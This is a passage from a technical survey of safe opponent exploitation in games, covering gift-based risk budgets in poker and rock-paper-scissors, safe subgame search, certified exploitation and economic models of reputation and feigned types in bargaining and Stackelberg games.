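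The balance is calculated from the expected payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the action it saw, not from the points it scored. Using points would break the guarantee, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an agent using fictitious play risks whatever it has won so far in a two-round match, and the opponent opens with rock. The agent randomises evenly, so a third of the time it plays paper and wins a point. It then risks that point by playing paper again, because rock is the only action it has seen. An opponent who expects this plays scissors and takes the point back. If the agent drew or lost the first round, it has no winnings to risk, so it randomises evenly again and scores 0 on average in the second round. Its expected final score is 0 after a win, 0 after a draw and −1 after a loss, which averages −1/3. The average is negative because the agent risks points it won by luck.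 When the balance is calculated from expected payoffs, it is 0 after the first round in all three cases, because even randomisation has an expected payoff of 0 against rock.

Rock-paper-scissors becomes a game with gifts if the opponent may also pass, which gives the agent half a point whatever the agent plays. A perfect opponent would never pass, so the value of the game is still 0 and the agent's equilibrium strategy is still to randomise evenly. In this example, the agent expects the same 50-25-25 mixture of rock, paper and scissors as before whenever the opponent doesn't pass. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent doesn't update this model.

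| Round | Balance before | Agent's rock, paper, scissors | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Pass | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | Rock | +0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1/3, 7/12, 1/12 | Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

The opponent's pass gives the agent enough of a lead to risk its first deviation. That deviation succeeds, so in round 3 the agent can safely play the full best response. The opponent then finds the right reply and wins back everything, including its original gift, but it can't get ahead. From round 5, the agent randomises evenly until the opponent passes again. If the opponent had kept playing rock in rounds 3 and 4, the agent would have gained another point in each.

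Two simpler algorithms never use a partial deviation. Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible plays whichever equilibrium strategy does best against the model, and switches to the full best response when the balance covers that response's worst-case loss. In this game the switch requires a balance of 1, so one pass isn't enough. Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation exploits fully only once the balance covers the worst-case loss for every remaining round. If the opponent passes in every tenth round of a 100-round match, the balance after round 90 is 4.5, which is enough for full exploitation only in the last four rounds.

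### Tests in Kuhn poker

In poker the agent sees only part of the opponent's strategy. If an opponent calls a bet with the lowest card, the agent can learn that this happened, but not what the opponent would have done with another card. The algorithms therefore assume that the opponent made the observed moves with the card it held, and would do the agent as much harm as possible in every other situation. This assumption can understate the gift but never overstates it. The agent must also see the opponent's card after each hand, although in ordinary poker players needn't show a hand they have folded.

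Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their algorithms in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. Each player puts in one chip and receives a card. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold. The higher card wins if nobody folds. If both play perfectly, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because the second player acts with more information. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, used the same four kinds of opponent in larger versions of the game, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. Their agent always went first and played matches of 1,000 hands, with each match repeated 40,000 times.

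A random opponent chose each of its actions with equal probability. A "sophisticated" one stayed within 0.2 of equilibrium play at each decision. A dynamic one played randomly for the first 100 hands, then switched to a best response to the agent's strategy for the other 900. The last opponent played a close approximation of equilibrium. The table gives the agent's average winnings per hand, in chips, in the six-card game when it started from a nearly exact equilibrium strategy. The value of the game to the agent is about −0.061, so a negative result can still be good.

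| Agent's method | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy throughout | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 | −0.061 |
| Exploit only at the end | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 | −0.061 |
| Exploit fully when covered | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 | −0.061 |
| Risk what has been won in expectation | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 | −0.061 |

Risking expected winnings almost doubled the profit against the random opponent. It gained very little against the sophisticated one, which played too close to equilibrium to give the algorithm much to risk. In the version with four bet sizes, the same algorithm improved the result against the sophisticated opponent from −0.027 to −0.010, so the potential gain depends on the game as well as the opponent.

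The dynamic opponent comes closest to a deceiver, since it gives gifts for 100 hands and then exploits whatever the agent does. It still failed to push the agent down to the value of the game. One reason is that the agent's cautious accounting undercounts its gifts, so it never stakes all of them. Saving the exploitation for the end did worst against this opponent, which had stopped making mistakes by then. Jeary and Turrini did not compare against an unrestricted best response, so their results don't show how much profit the agent gave up against the random player by playing safely.

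### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy. In large games, agents usually have only an approximation, often computed for a simplified game and then translated back to the full one. Such a strategy can earn less than the value of the game against some opponents, even when the agent isn't trying to exploit them.

Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy $s_0$,

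$$v'=\min_a u(s_0,a),$$

and count gifts from there. They call the result *prime-safe*. Over any number of rounds, the agent's expected average is at least $v'$, so attempts at exploitation never make its guarantee worse than it already was. The balance works as before, except that any payoff above $v'$ now adds to it.

This lower benchmark can make a weak starting strategy more profitable than a strong one. In the six-card game, a strategy translated from a three-card game had a worst case of −0.098 a hand and, when played unaided, earned only 0.036 against the random opponent. With the algorithm that risks expected winnings, it earned 0.481, compared with 0.270 for the nearly exact strategy. Few opponents fully exploit a weak strategy's flaws, so it usually does better than its worst case even against competent play, and the algorithm can risk the difference on bolder exploitation. Against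 the near-equilibrium opponent, for example, the unaided three-card strategy lost 0.071 a hand, 0.027 less than in its worst case.

The three-card agent gets its extra budget from a weaker guarantee, which over 1,000 hands is about 37 chips lower than the nearly exact agent's. Against the dynamic opponent, which searches for weaknesses, it averaged −0.047, compared with −0.035 for the nearly exact agent. An agent with an exact equilibrium strategy could deliberately make the same trade-off by accepting a lower guarantee. This would amount to a constant allowance per hand instead of the shrinking one in Safe Policy Selection.

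Finding the best strategy within a loss limit takes more computation than finding an ordinary best response. Jeary and Turrini suggest that exploiting fully when the balance allows may therefore be more practical, even though it earned less.

### Gifts as bait

An opponent might give small gifts on purpose, wait for the agent to start exploiting, and then win them back. This plan can't produce a net gain against the exact version of the algorithm. With each gift, the opponent loses exactly as much as it adds to the balance, and the balance is the most it can recover in expectation. The four-round match above shows the best result such a plan can achieve. The opponent gave up half a point to draw the agent out, lost another 0.75 in round 2, and finished level.

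Raising the stakes later, which made baiting profitable against fictitious play, doesn't help the opponent here either, provided the agent measures its balance in points. If the opponent passes once and the next round is worth three times as much, the agent may risk half a point, which is 1/6 at the ordinary scale. It therefore plays rock a third of the time, paper half the time and scissors a sixth. Playing scissors then wins the opponent $3\times 1/6$, or half a point, on average, which is exactly what it lost by passing. An agent that ignored the new stakes when setting its limit would risk 1.5 points and could end up a point behind.

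But the agent can do worse than if it had never exploited. In the four-round match, an agent that randomised evenly throughout would have kept the half point from the pass. The guarantee covers only the value of the game, so the agent can lose anything it has won above that. An opponent who lost points through honest mistakes can therefore win them back when the agent tries to exploit. Ge and colleagues class Ganzfried and Sandholm's work among methods that are safe but don't exploit robustly. If its model is poor, the agent may lose the gifts it has received, even to an opponent who isn't trying to deceive it.

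The guarantee that the opponent can't gain from baiting also depends on the game being zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, the agent can keep the same balance relative to its safety value and still be guaranteed that value, but the opponent's losses no longer equal the agent's gains. If the agent gains half a point from a gift that loses the opponent only a tenth, and the opponent later gains half a point by taking it back, the opponent comes out ahead while the agent still gets its safety value.

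## How is safety kept in large games and with incomplete data?

The guarantees described so far depend on calculations that cover the whole game. An agent using restricted Nash responses, for example, must re-solve a modified version of the whole game whenever its model changes. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much processor time this takes in Flop hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em. Ten seconds per round was too little for the restricted response to converge. With about 190 seconds, it won roughly as much as the paper's own method did with ten, but it was far more exploitable. Large games also leave gaps in the data, because the agent rarely reaches some situations and often can't see which cards the opponent held.

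### Searching part of the game

Search methods first compute a *blueprint*, a complete strategy that is usually close to equilibrium. They then recompute only the *subgame*, the part of the game that the players have reached. Chess programs similarly search from the current position. Poker is harder because the position includes the opponent's hidden cards, and the opponent's earlier choices affect which cards it is likely to hold. If the agent refines its play against one mix of hands, the opponent can change its earlier choices to reach the subgame with a different mix.

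Suppose the opponent enters a subgame with either a strong hand or a weak one, and the model assigns an 80% probability to the weak hand. Against the blueprint, the opponent's best play from there wins 2 chips with a strong hand and loses 1 with a weak hand. The agent can keep the blueprint or switch to one of two refinements.

| Agent's strategy | Opponent's best result, strong hand | Opponent's best result, weak hand | Agent's average improvement if the model is right | Agent's improvement in the worst case |
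|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious refinement | 2 | −1.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Bold refinement | 2.5 | −2 | 0.70 | −0.5 |

Liu and colleagues' Safe Exploitation Search weights the average improvement by α and the worst case by 1 − α. In this example, it picks the bold refinement when α is above about 0.48.

Its safety guarantee depends on the opponent. Let Δ measure how far the blueprint's values are from those of the best strategy that differs from it only inside the subgames. The search can then leave the agent more exploitable than that best strategy by at most

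$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha},$$

where τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated chance of a hand and its chance in equilibrium. At α = 0 the limit is 2Δ, the same as for a standard search that doesn't try to exploit anyone. At α = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 it is 5Δ. If the model has the opponent arriving with some hand more than about 2.17 times as often as an equilibrium player would, there is no limit at all. An opponent that far from equilibrium may be well worth exploiting, so the guarantee is weakest where the temptation is greatest.

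Safe Exploitation Search uses the model only to estimate which hands the opponent brings into the subgame, and then prepares for perfect play by the opponent. Liu and colleagues found that this protects it from modelling errors by testing a variant that also used the model inside the subgame. With no weight on exploitation, both versions had an exploitability of 29 and won 5 from the opponent, in the paper's units. With a slightly wrong model and a weight of 0.7, the variant's exploitability rose to 134 and it lost 27, while Safe Exploitation Search had an exploitability of 42 and won 6.

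### No more exploitable than the blueprint

In large games the blueprint is exploitable because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. Ge and colleagues therefore call a method *adaptation safe* if the strategy it produces is no more exploitable than the blueprint, for any blueprint. Their definition applies to each strategy separately, whereas Jeary and Turrini used a similar benchmark for the average over a match.

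Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors blueprint that plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. It loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Swapping the frequencies of rock and paper wins an average of 0.25 a round against that opponent and makes the strategy no more exploitable.

Their search method, OX-Search, maximises the average improvement under the model, provided that the opponent's best result doesn't rise for any hand they might hold. In the table above, it must choose the cautious refinement because the bold one gives an extra half chip to an opponent who has a strong hand. The condition doesn't depend on the model, so a bad model, even one the opponent planted, can't make the agent more exploitable than it was before.

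Ge and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the improvement. Suppose some refinement would improve the agent's result by at least δ against every hand. If the opponent plays perfectly from then on, OX-Search improves the agent's expected result by at least (1 − ε)δ, where ε is the largest proportion by which the model overstates the chance of a hand. For example, if the model's largest overstatement is giving a hand an 80% chance when the true chance is 60%, ε is 0.25 and the agent gains at least three quarters of δ. In the example in the table, δ is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

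These results hold for an exact solution. The real-time version caps the penalty for breaking the condition, so exploitability can rise by up to the range of payoffs divided by the cap.

In tests on Leduc and Flop hold'em against opponents close to equilibrium, OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint at every level of modelling error. A real-time version of the restricted response became more exploitable as the errors grew, though it won more in Leduc when the errors were small. The strict condition leaves the agent less room to deviate from a better blueprint. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, the agent can only move to other equilibrium strategies, and rock-paper-scissors has no others.

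### Looking only a few moves ahead

Some subgames are still too large to solve to the end. Depth-limited search looks a few moves ahead and uses a value function, often a neural network, to estimate what the rest of the game is worth. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses*, Milec and colleagues combined this search with the restricted Nash response, so the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ in the searched part of the game and otherwise plays freely there.

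The difficulty was measuring the risk. Search programs normally attach a small artificial game, called a gadget, to the top of a subgame to represent what the opponent could have done earlier. The usual gadgets work if the strategy never gets worse, but an exploiting agent makes its strategy worse on purpose and needs a measure of how much worse. In a small coin game built to show the problem, the true loss was 3 points. One standard gadget gave 3.5, an overestimate that would make an agent exploit too little, and another gave 2, an underestimate that would make it take more risk than intended.

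Milec and colleagues' solution keeps all the earlier parts of the game in the calculation. The total work grows with the square of the game's length, which is manageable in poker but not in a long game such as Stratego. The method preserves the link between risk and gain. Exploitability is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the gain, plus terms for errors in the value function and in the solving, which add up over the subgames. In Leduc at $p=0.5$, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain, but it could exceed the gain when the value function was imperfect and the opponent played almost perfectly.

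In the same experiments, Safe Exploitation Search's caution limited its gains to only slightly more than those of the best equilibrium strategy. It can't exploit anyone in a game with no hidden information, since there are no hidden hands to estimate.

A depth-limited search can also miss some of the opponent's mistakes. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec and colleagues use the example of Battleships on a two-by-two grid with a single one-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the agent should put its ship there. A search that included only one or two of the opponent's future moves scored 0.25, the value of the game, because it assumed the opponent would shoot sensibly after that. The search had to include three of the opponent's moves to find the winning placement.

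The 2025 method gives each player a short list of complete strategies to choose from at the depth limit. In the branch where the opponent follows the model, the model replaces the opponent's list, so the agent can see all the predicted mistakes. The method found the right placement at every depth. The paper proves that it matches the exact restricted response if the lists include every pure strategy worth considering, but a five-by-five board with two small ships has about $10^{25}$ of these. Shorter lists lack this guarantee, though a list of four strategies matched the restricted response exactly on the two-by-two grid. In Leduc, with only two strategies on the agent's list, the method could no longer produce an unexploitable strategy at any $p$.

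### Checking the strategy before playing it

All of these methods make a strategy safe by the way they build it. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, the agent instead measures the worst case of the finished strategy, and plays the strategy only if that worst case is within a budget. The agent starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at six set points in an 800-hand match.

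The agent first looks for departures from equilibrium. In Leduc, it sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise. For each action in each group, it keeps a confidence interval for the action's frequency that stays valid however often the agent checks it. The agent acts on a departure only when the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions about the data, the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%.

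The agent then builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the value in each interval that is closest to equilibrium play. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in some group of situations, and the interval for this opponent is 45% to 75%. The model assumes 45%, the smallest departure from equilibrium consistent with the data. Where the agent hasn't confirmed any departure, the model assumes equilibrium play.

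Next, the agent solves for a restricted response at its current $p$ and computes exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that amount exceeds the budget, the agent lowers $p$. Otherwise it tries up to two higher values and keeps the highest that stays within the budget. It then plays that strategy unchanged, since any change would invalidate the certificate.

The expected loss per hand therefore can't exceed the budget (apart from a small numerical error in the value of the game), even against an opponent who knows the agent's strategy. If the model is wrong, the agent may miss a gain or lose chips on a useless deviation, but its expected loss stays within the budget. However, the budget applies to each hand separately, and the agent doesn't deduct earlier losses from it. At the budget of 0.15 chips in the Leduc tests, the guarantee allows an expected loss of 120 chips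 over 800 hands, while Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance would allow none.

The researchers tested the method against 24 artificial opponents, half with one or two glaring mistakes and half with small biases spread over many decisions.

| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
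| Restricted response at fixed $p=0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The gate plays the equilibrium strategy, tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands, and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the weakness. The certified agent gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. Against three opponents, the gate never reached a decision and lost money on its tests. But the gate is a weak competitor, and the certified agent beat the fixed restricted response by only 8%. That response also stayed within the budget, though its design didn't guarantee this.

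To audit the guarantee, the researchers tested the agent against three kinds of changing opponent over a total of 36,000 hands of Leduc, a larger version of Leduc and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. They found no violation beyond a numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. One opponent computed a perfect reply to every new strategy. In Leduc, its highest expected win on any hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly the certified limit. Another opponent showed a strong bias as bait and then punished the agent's response. It won an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 against the same agent without a budget. Since the limit follows from a proof, the audit mainly tests whether the program implements it correctly.

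The agent's gains depend on how much it can confirm. For example, it needs roughly a thousand observations to establish that an opponent raises 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide between 40 and 155 per group. In runs with a test better suited to long matches, the agent acted against only one of the 12 opponents with scattered biases after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made a blunder that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips a hand. The agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely.

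In Leduc, the check takes about three milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to solve for the response. But the check has to go through the entire game, so it doesn't yet solve the problem of scale that led to search methods. The paper leaves certificates for full-size poker to future work.

### When folded hands hide the evidence

Observing more hands doesn't always improve a model of the opponent. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that a common Bayesian method, which compares a small sample of candidate strategies, can settle on the wrong one even if the true strategy is an exact average of the candidates. The paper's own method converges to the true strategy if different strategies would produce different observations and the agent keeps visiting every decision point. In the three-card game of Kuhn poker, it came within 0.003 chips a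 hand of a best response. But both conditions can fail, because folded hands can make different strategies look the same and an exploiting agent may avoid some decision points.

Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, analyses the effect of folding. A player who folds doesn't show its cards, so the agent sees them only in hands that reach a showdown. If it estimates how the opponent plays a given hand from showdowns alone, its estimate for action $a$ tends towards

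$$p(a)\,\frac{P(\text{showdown}\mid a)}{P(\text{showdown})},$$

where $p(a)$ is the true probability and all the probabilities are for that hand in that situation. A fold never leads to a showdown, so the estimated probability of folding is zero, whatever the truth. As data accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong answer.

Counting public folds only partly solves this. Suppose two opponents each face a bet 1,000 times, half with a strong hand and half with a weak one. One folds 50 strong hands and 300 weak ones, while the other folds 175 of each. The agent sees 350 folds from both, but the right reply to each may differ. If the agent often folds later in the hand, it won't see enough of the hands they called with to tell the two opponents apart.

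Guo's remedy is a *probe*, a strategy that takes the agent to the decision in question and then checks or calls to the end, so that every hand the opponent doesn't fold reaches a showdown. The agent can then infer what the opponent folded by subtraction. If it expects the opponent to have held about 500 weak hands and sees the opponent call with 200 of them, the opponent must have folded about 300.

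Probing usually means playing worse than the blueprint, so Guo requires every probe to keep the worst-case payoff within a fixed amount ρ, the *slack*, of the blueprint's own guarantee. The slack determines how often the agent can reach a given decision point, and Guo calls the highest possible frequency the *safe observation capacity*. The number of hands required is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\pi\,\epsilon^2},$$

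where κ is the capacity, π is the chance that the opponent does its part in reaching the point and doesn't fold there, and ε is the acceptable error. If κ is 2% and π is a half, one hand in a hundred is informative, so 10,000 useful observations take a million hands. For a decision point that the blueprint never reaches, halving a small slack doubles the number of hands. Other methods can't do substantially better, since Guo also proves a nearly matching lower limit under certain conditions.

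The tests used a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em, with a million hands and a slack of half a chip. Guo's agent used a fifth of the hands to look for unusual public behaviour and the rest to probe it. The table shows gains, in chips per hand, over the blueprint's guarantee. The certified gain is what the agent could guarantee with 90% confidence from its data, and the actual gain is in brackets.

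| Opponent's weakness | Public data only | Random probes | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too much in the last round | 0.485 (0.688) | 0.588 (0.765) | 0.692 (0.810) |
| Folds too much in the round before | 0.045 (0.080) | 0.071 (0.138) | 0.093 (0.126) |
| Calls badly in hands that reach showdown | 0.232 (0.310) | 0.294 (0.397) | 0.297 (0.377) |

Probing helped in every case. Targeting the probes raised the certified gain against both opponents who folded too much, but random probes produced a higher average actual gain in the last two rows. Against an equilibrium player, the targeted method flagged nothing suspicious and followed the blueprint.

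Some deviations don't show up in public data, as with the pair of opponents who each fold 350 times. To catch these, Guo reserves some probes for a fixed list of decision points, whether or not anything looks unusual. In a test with such an opponent, the agent could never use public data to certify more than the blueprint's guarantee of −0.065 chips, however many hands it saw. With 3,000 hands, the probes detected the deviation in all 100 runs and raised no false alarm in 100 runs against a normal opponent. A version that then exploited the deviation could certify 0.655 chips after a million hands.

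A slack of half a chip per hand is large compared with these gains. Over 800,000 probing hands, it would allow a perfect opponent to win up to 400,000 chips more than it would against the blueprint. With a slack of 0.1, the certified gain against the opponent who folded too much in the last round was 0.271, compared with 0.174 from public data. Guo's estimates also assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. An opponent who changes strategy after the probes can still mislead the agent about the gain, but cannot push the agent's expected loss past the slack.

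### Learned exploiters without a certificate

A neural network can learn to model and exploit opponents without solving a game during play. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in two stages to play Leduc. The network first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing the equilibrium strategy. It then learned to imitate best responses, and training pulled it more strongly back towards equilibrium when the opponent had few weaknesses.

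Against 12 opponents it had not trained on, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 more big blinds per hand than the equilibrium strategy (a big blind is the standard unit of betting). Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom StratFormer won 0.821 more. It did better than the equilibrium strategy against eight of the 12, but 0.171 worse against one that called slightly too often, probably because StratFormer bluffed too much.

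Caen and colleagues judge its safety by its results against an equilibrium player, to whom it lost 0.05 a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. This is a poor test of the worst case because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even someone who always plays paper breaks even on average against an equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues leave formal limits on exploitability to future work.

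In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a similar network on complete records of past hands. In Leduc it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from flawed opponents, twice as much as a version trained only against copies of itself, and it did about as well against flawed opponents it hadn't met in training. The training assumes that flawed opponents don't adapt, and the network's reported success against equilibrium players doesn't show how it would do against an opponent that adapts to exploit it.

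The certificate in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its strategy. In a game as small as Leduc, a program could therefore compute the worst-case loss of a network's strategy before each hand and return to equilibrium play whenever that loss exceeded the budget.

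## What does a partner gain by pretending to be another type?

A partner *feigns a type* when it consistently behaves as a different type would, so that the agent will treat it differently. Suppose an agent and a partner have ten units to divide in each of 30 rounds. The agent offers the partner a share, and if the partner refuses, neither gets anything that round. This partner is flexible, meaning it would rather accept 2 than get nothing. But some partners are stubborn and refuse anything below 6, and this one imitates them. The agent offers 2 for six rounds, concludes from the refusals that the partner is stubborn, and offers 6 for the remaining 24. The partner earns 144, compared with 60 if it had accepted 2 every time. The agent earns 96 instead of 240.

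The partner loses 2 units each time it refuses and gains an extra 4 in each round after the agent gives in. If the agent gives in after $k$ of $n$ rounds, the partner earns $6(n-k)$ rather than $2n$, so it gains from pretending whenever $k<2n/3$. Over 30 rounds, the partner could refuse for 19 and still earn more than it would without pretending.

The agent could instead offer 6 from the start, which earns it 120 from either type. It could also never offer more than 2. A flexible partner who knows that the agent won't yield accepts at once, so the agent earns 240 from flexible partners and nothing from stubborn ones. If a share $s$ of partners is truly stubborn, never yielding earns $240(1-s)$ on average, which is more than 120 when $s$ is below one half. Giving in after six refusals is worse than offering 6 from the start, because the agent ends up making the same offer but loses six rounds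 first.

Never yielding works only if the partner believes the agent won't yield. When only stubborn partners refuse an offer of 2, a refusal proves that the partner is stubborn, and the agent would then do better to offer 6. A flexible partner who foresees this will refuse as well. The agent therefore has to keep offering 2 even when it's sure the partner will refuse, and it loses 8 units in every round that a flexible partner spends testing whether it will yield.

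### Reputation

Economists first analysed this kind of pretence as a way for firms to scare off competitors. In Reinhard Selten's *chain-store paradox*, a monopolist faces a series of rivals, each deciding in turn whether to enter one of its markets. It can fight each entrant with a price war that hurts both sides, or share the market. In theory every rival enters and the monopolist never fights, even though fighting early seems a good way to deter later rivals. In the last market there is nobody left to deter, so the monopolist will share. The last rival knows this and will enter whatever happened before, so fighting the second-last rival would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market.

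*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) removed the paradox by adding a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. If the agent can offer only 2 or 6, the bargaining example is a case of this model, where offering 2 corresponds to entry and refusing corresponds to fighting. The agent gains from offering 2 only if the partner is at least 50% likely to accept. A stubborn partner always refuses, so by Bayes' rule, each refusal of such an offer at least doubles the probability that the partner is stubborn. Starting from 1%, that probability can double only six times without passing 100%, so an agent that reasons this way will test the partner at most six times.

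In their equilibrium, the agent doesn't test the partner early in the match, because a flexible partner would certainly refuse 2 to protect its reputation. With a 1% chance of stubbornness and 30 rounds, the agent offers 6 for the first 24 rounds and starts testing in the last six, where a flexible partner averages 2 a round. The flexible partner earns 156 on average, which is more than it earned by refusing six times, and it doesn't have to refuse anything in the first 24 rounds. The agent averages about 139. Kreps and Wilson found that, with payoffs like these, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness keeps rivals out while more than ten markets remain.

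Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming that rivals slightly doubt everything they believe about the firm, including whether it follows a fixed rule such as always fighting. A reputation is worth more when the firm is patient and has many markets still to defend. As the doubt approaches zero, the chance that the firm ever has to fight also approaches zero, but the chance that its threat deters a rival does not. A partner can therefore profit from pretending to be another type while giving the agent almost no behaviour to learn from.

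*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives a more general result. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and can see all earlier moves. The opponents believe there is some positive probability, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always plays the action the long-lived player would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least almost as high as if it could publicly commit to that action.

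Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, proves this with the same kind of counting. If the committed type has initial probability $\mu$ and the player always imitates it, the opponents can give the imitated action a probability below $q$ in at most

$$\frac{\ln \mu}{\ln q}$$

rounds. For $\mu$ = 1% and $q$ = 50%, this is 6.6, so at most six rounds. The opponents need not become convinced that the player is the committed type. They only have to expect it to go on acting like one.

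The theorem covers opponents who play once, and Wolitzky explains why it can fail when both sides are equally patient. An agent that expects to meet the partner again may suspect that the partner will behave differently once the agent gives in, and it can't tell from past refusals what the partner would do then. Reputations can also fade when opponents see only noisy evidence of the player's actions. A player with a good reputation then gains by occasionally departing from the behavior that earned it, and under fairly general conditions these lapses eventually destroy the reputation.

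An agent can also defend itself by leaving. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that if play can end permanently, it may end before a reputation forms. In the bargaining example, an agent that leaves for good after two refusals gives the partner little chance to build a reputation for stubbornness. But the agent also gives up the 4 units a round it could have earned from a truly stubborn partner, so leaving makes most sense when it has a better alternative.

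Having an alternative doesn't always lead to a better price, however. In *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), Fanning studies a buyer and a seller who might each be committed to a fixed price. Only the buyer knows what the good and its alternative are worth to it. When true commitment is very rare and many fixed prices are possible, the seller names a price below either the worst alternative any buyer might have or half the lowest value any buyer might place on the good, whichever is larger. If every buyer values the good at 10 or more and has an alternative worth at least 3, the price stays below 5. The buyer accepts or leaves immediately, so a feigned fixed price no longer causes a long standoff, but some sales are lost.

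### When both sides may be stubborn

An agent can feign stubbornness too. When Kreps and Wilson made both firms uncertain about each other, the firms fought a price war, each hoping the other would give up first. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) develops this idea for two players dividing a sum. Each player may be an obstinate type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational player starts by choosing which obstinate type to imitate. If the two demands are incompatible, each player waits for the other to concede, and the delay makes the sum worth less to both.

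Let player $i$ demand the share $\alpha_i$, discount the future at rate $r_i$, and be obstinate with probability $z_i$. In equilibrium, after the first moment, player $i$ concedes at the constant rate

$$\lambda_i=\frac{r_j(1-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2-1},$$

where $j$ is the other player. This rate makes the other player indifferent between waiting and giving in. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate. If nobody conceded at the start, player $i$ would be certain to be obstinate by time $T_i=-\ln z_i/\lambda_i$. Both players must reach certainty at the same moment, because a rational player gives in once it knows the other never will. The player with the larger $T_i$ must therefore concede at the very start with enough probability to catch up.

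Copying a greedier type can weaken a bargainer's position. Suppose the agent demands 8 units out of ten and the partner demands 6. They are equally patient, and each is truly obstinate with probability 1%. The partner would get only 2 by giving in, so it loses little by waiting, and the agent has to concede only slowly to keep it indifferent between waiting and giving in. The agent's reputation for obstinacy therefore grows half as fast as the partner's. To make up the difference, the agent gives in immediately with probability 90%. A rational agent expects a payoff of 4, the same as if it accepted the partner's demand at once, while a rational partner expects 5.6. The agent would need a 10% chance of being truly obstinate to be as strong as the partner.

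If truly obstinate players become very rare and both players have many types to imitate, the delays disappear. Abreu and Gul show that payoffs are then inversely proportional to the players' discount rates, so two equally patient players each get half. A partner gains much less from pretending to be another type when the agent can credibly do the same, although both lose value to delay when obstinate players are more common.

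Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in laboratory experiments that included obstinate types, and human subjects imitated those types, broadly as the theory predicts.

### Imitation in Stackelberg games

When the row player commits first, the game of Up and Down becomes a *Stackelberg game*, with the row player as leader and the column player as follower. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try to infer them from its responses. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* how a follower can take advantage of this by always responding as another type would.

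In their example, a defender patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The defender gains 1 for catching the poacher in the first area and 0.99 in the second, and loses 1 if the poacher attacks the unpatrolled area. The poacher loses 1 if caught. A type A poacher gains 3 from a successful attack on the first area and 1/3 from one on the second, while a type B poacher gains 1 from either. The two types are equally likely.

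Against a poacher known to be type A, the defender's best strategy is to patrol the first area three quarters of the time. The poacher then attacks the first area and earns 0 on average, while the defender gets 0.5. Against type B, the defender patrols the areas equally and both sides get 0. A type A poacher can imitate B's responses until the defender switches to equal patrols, and then earn 1 instead of 0.

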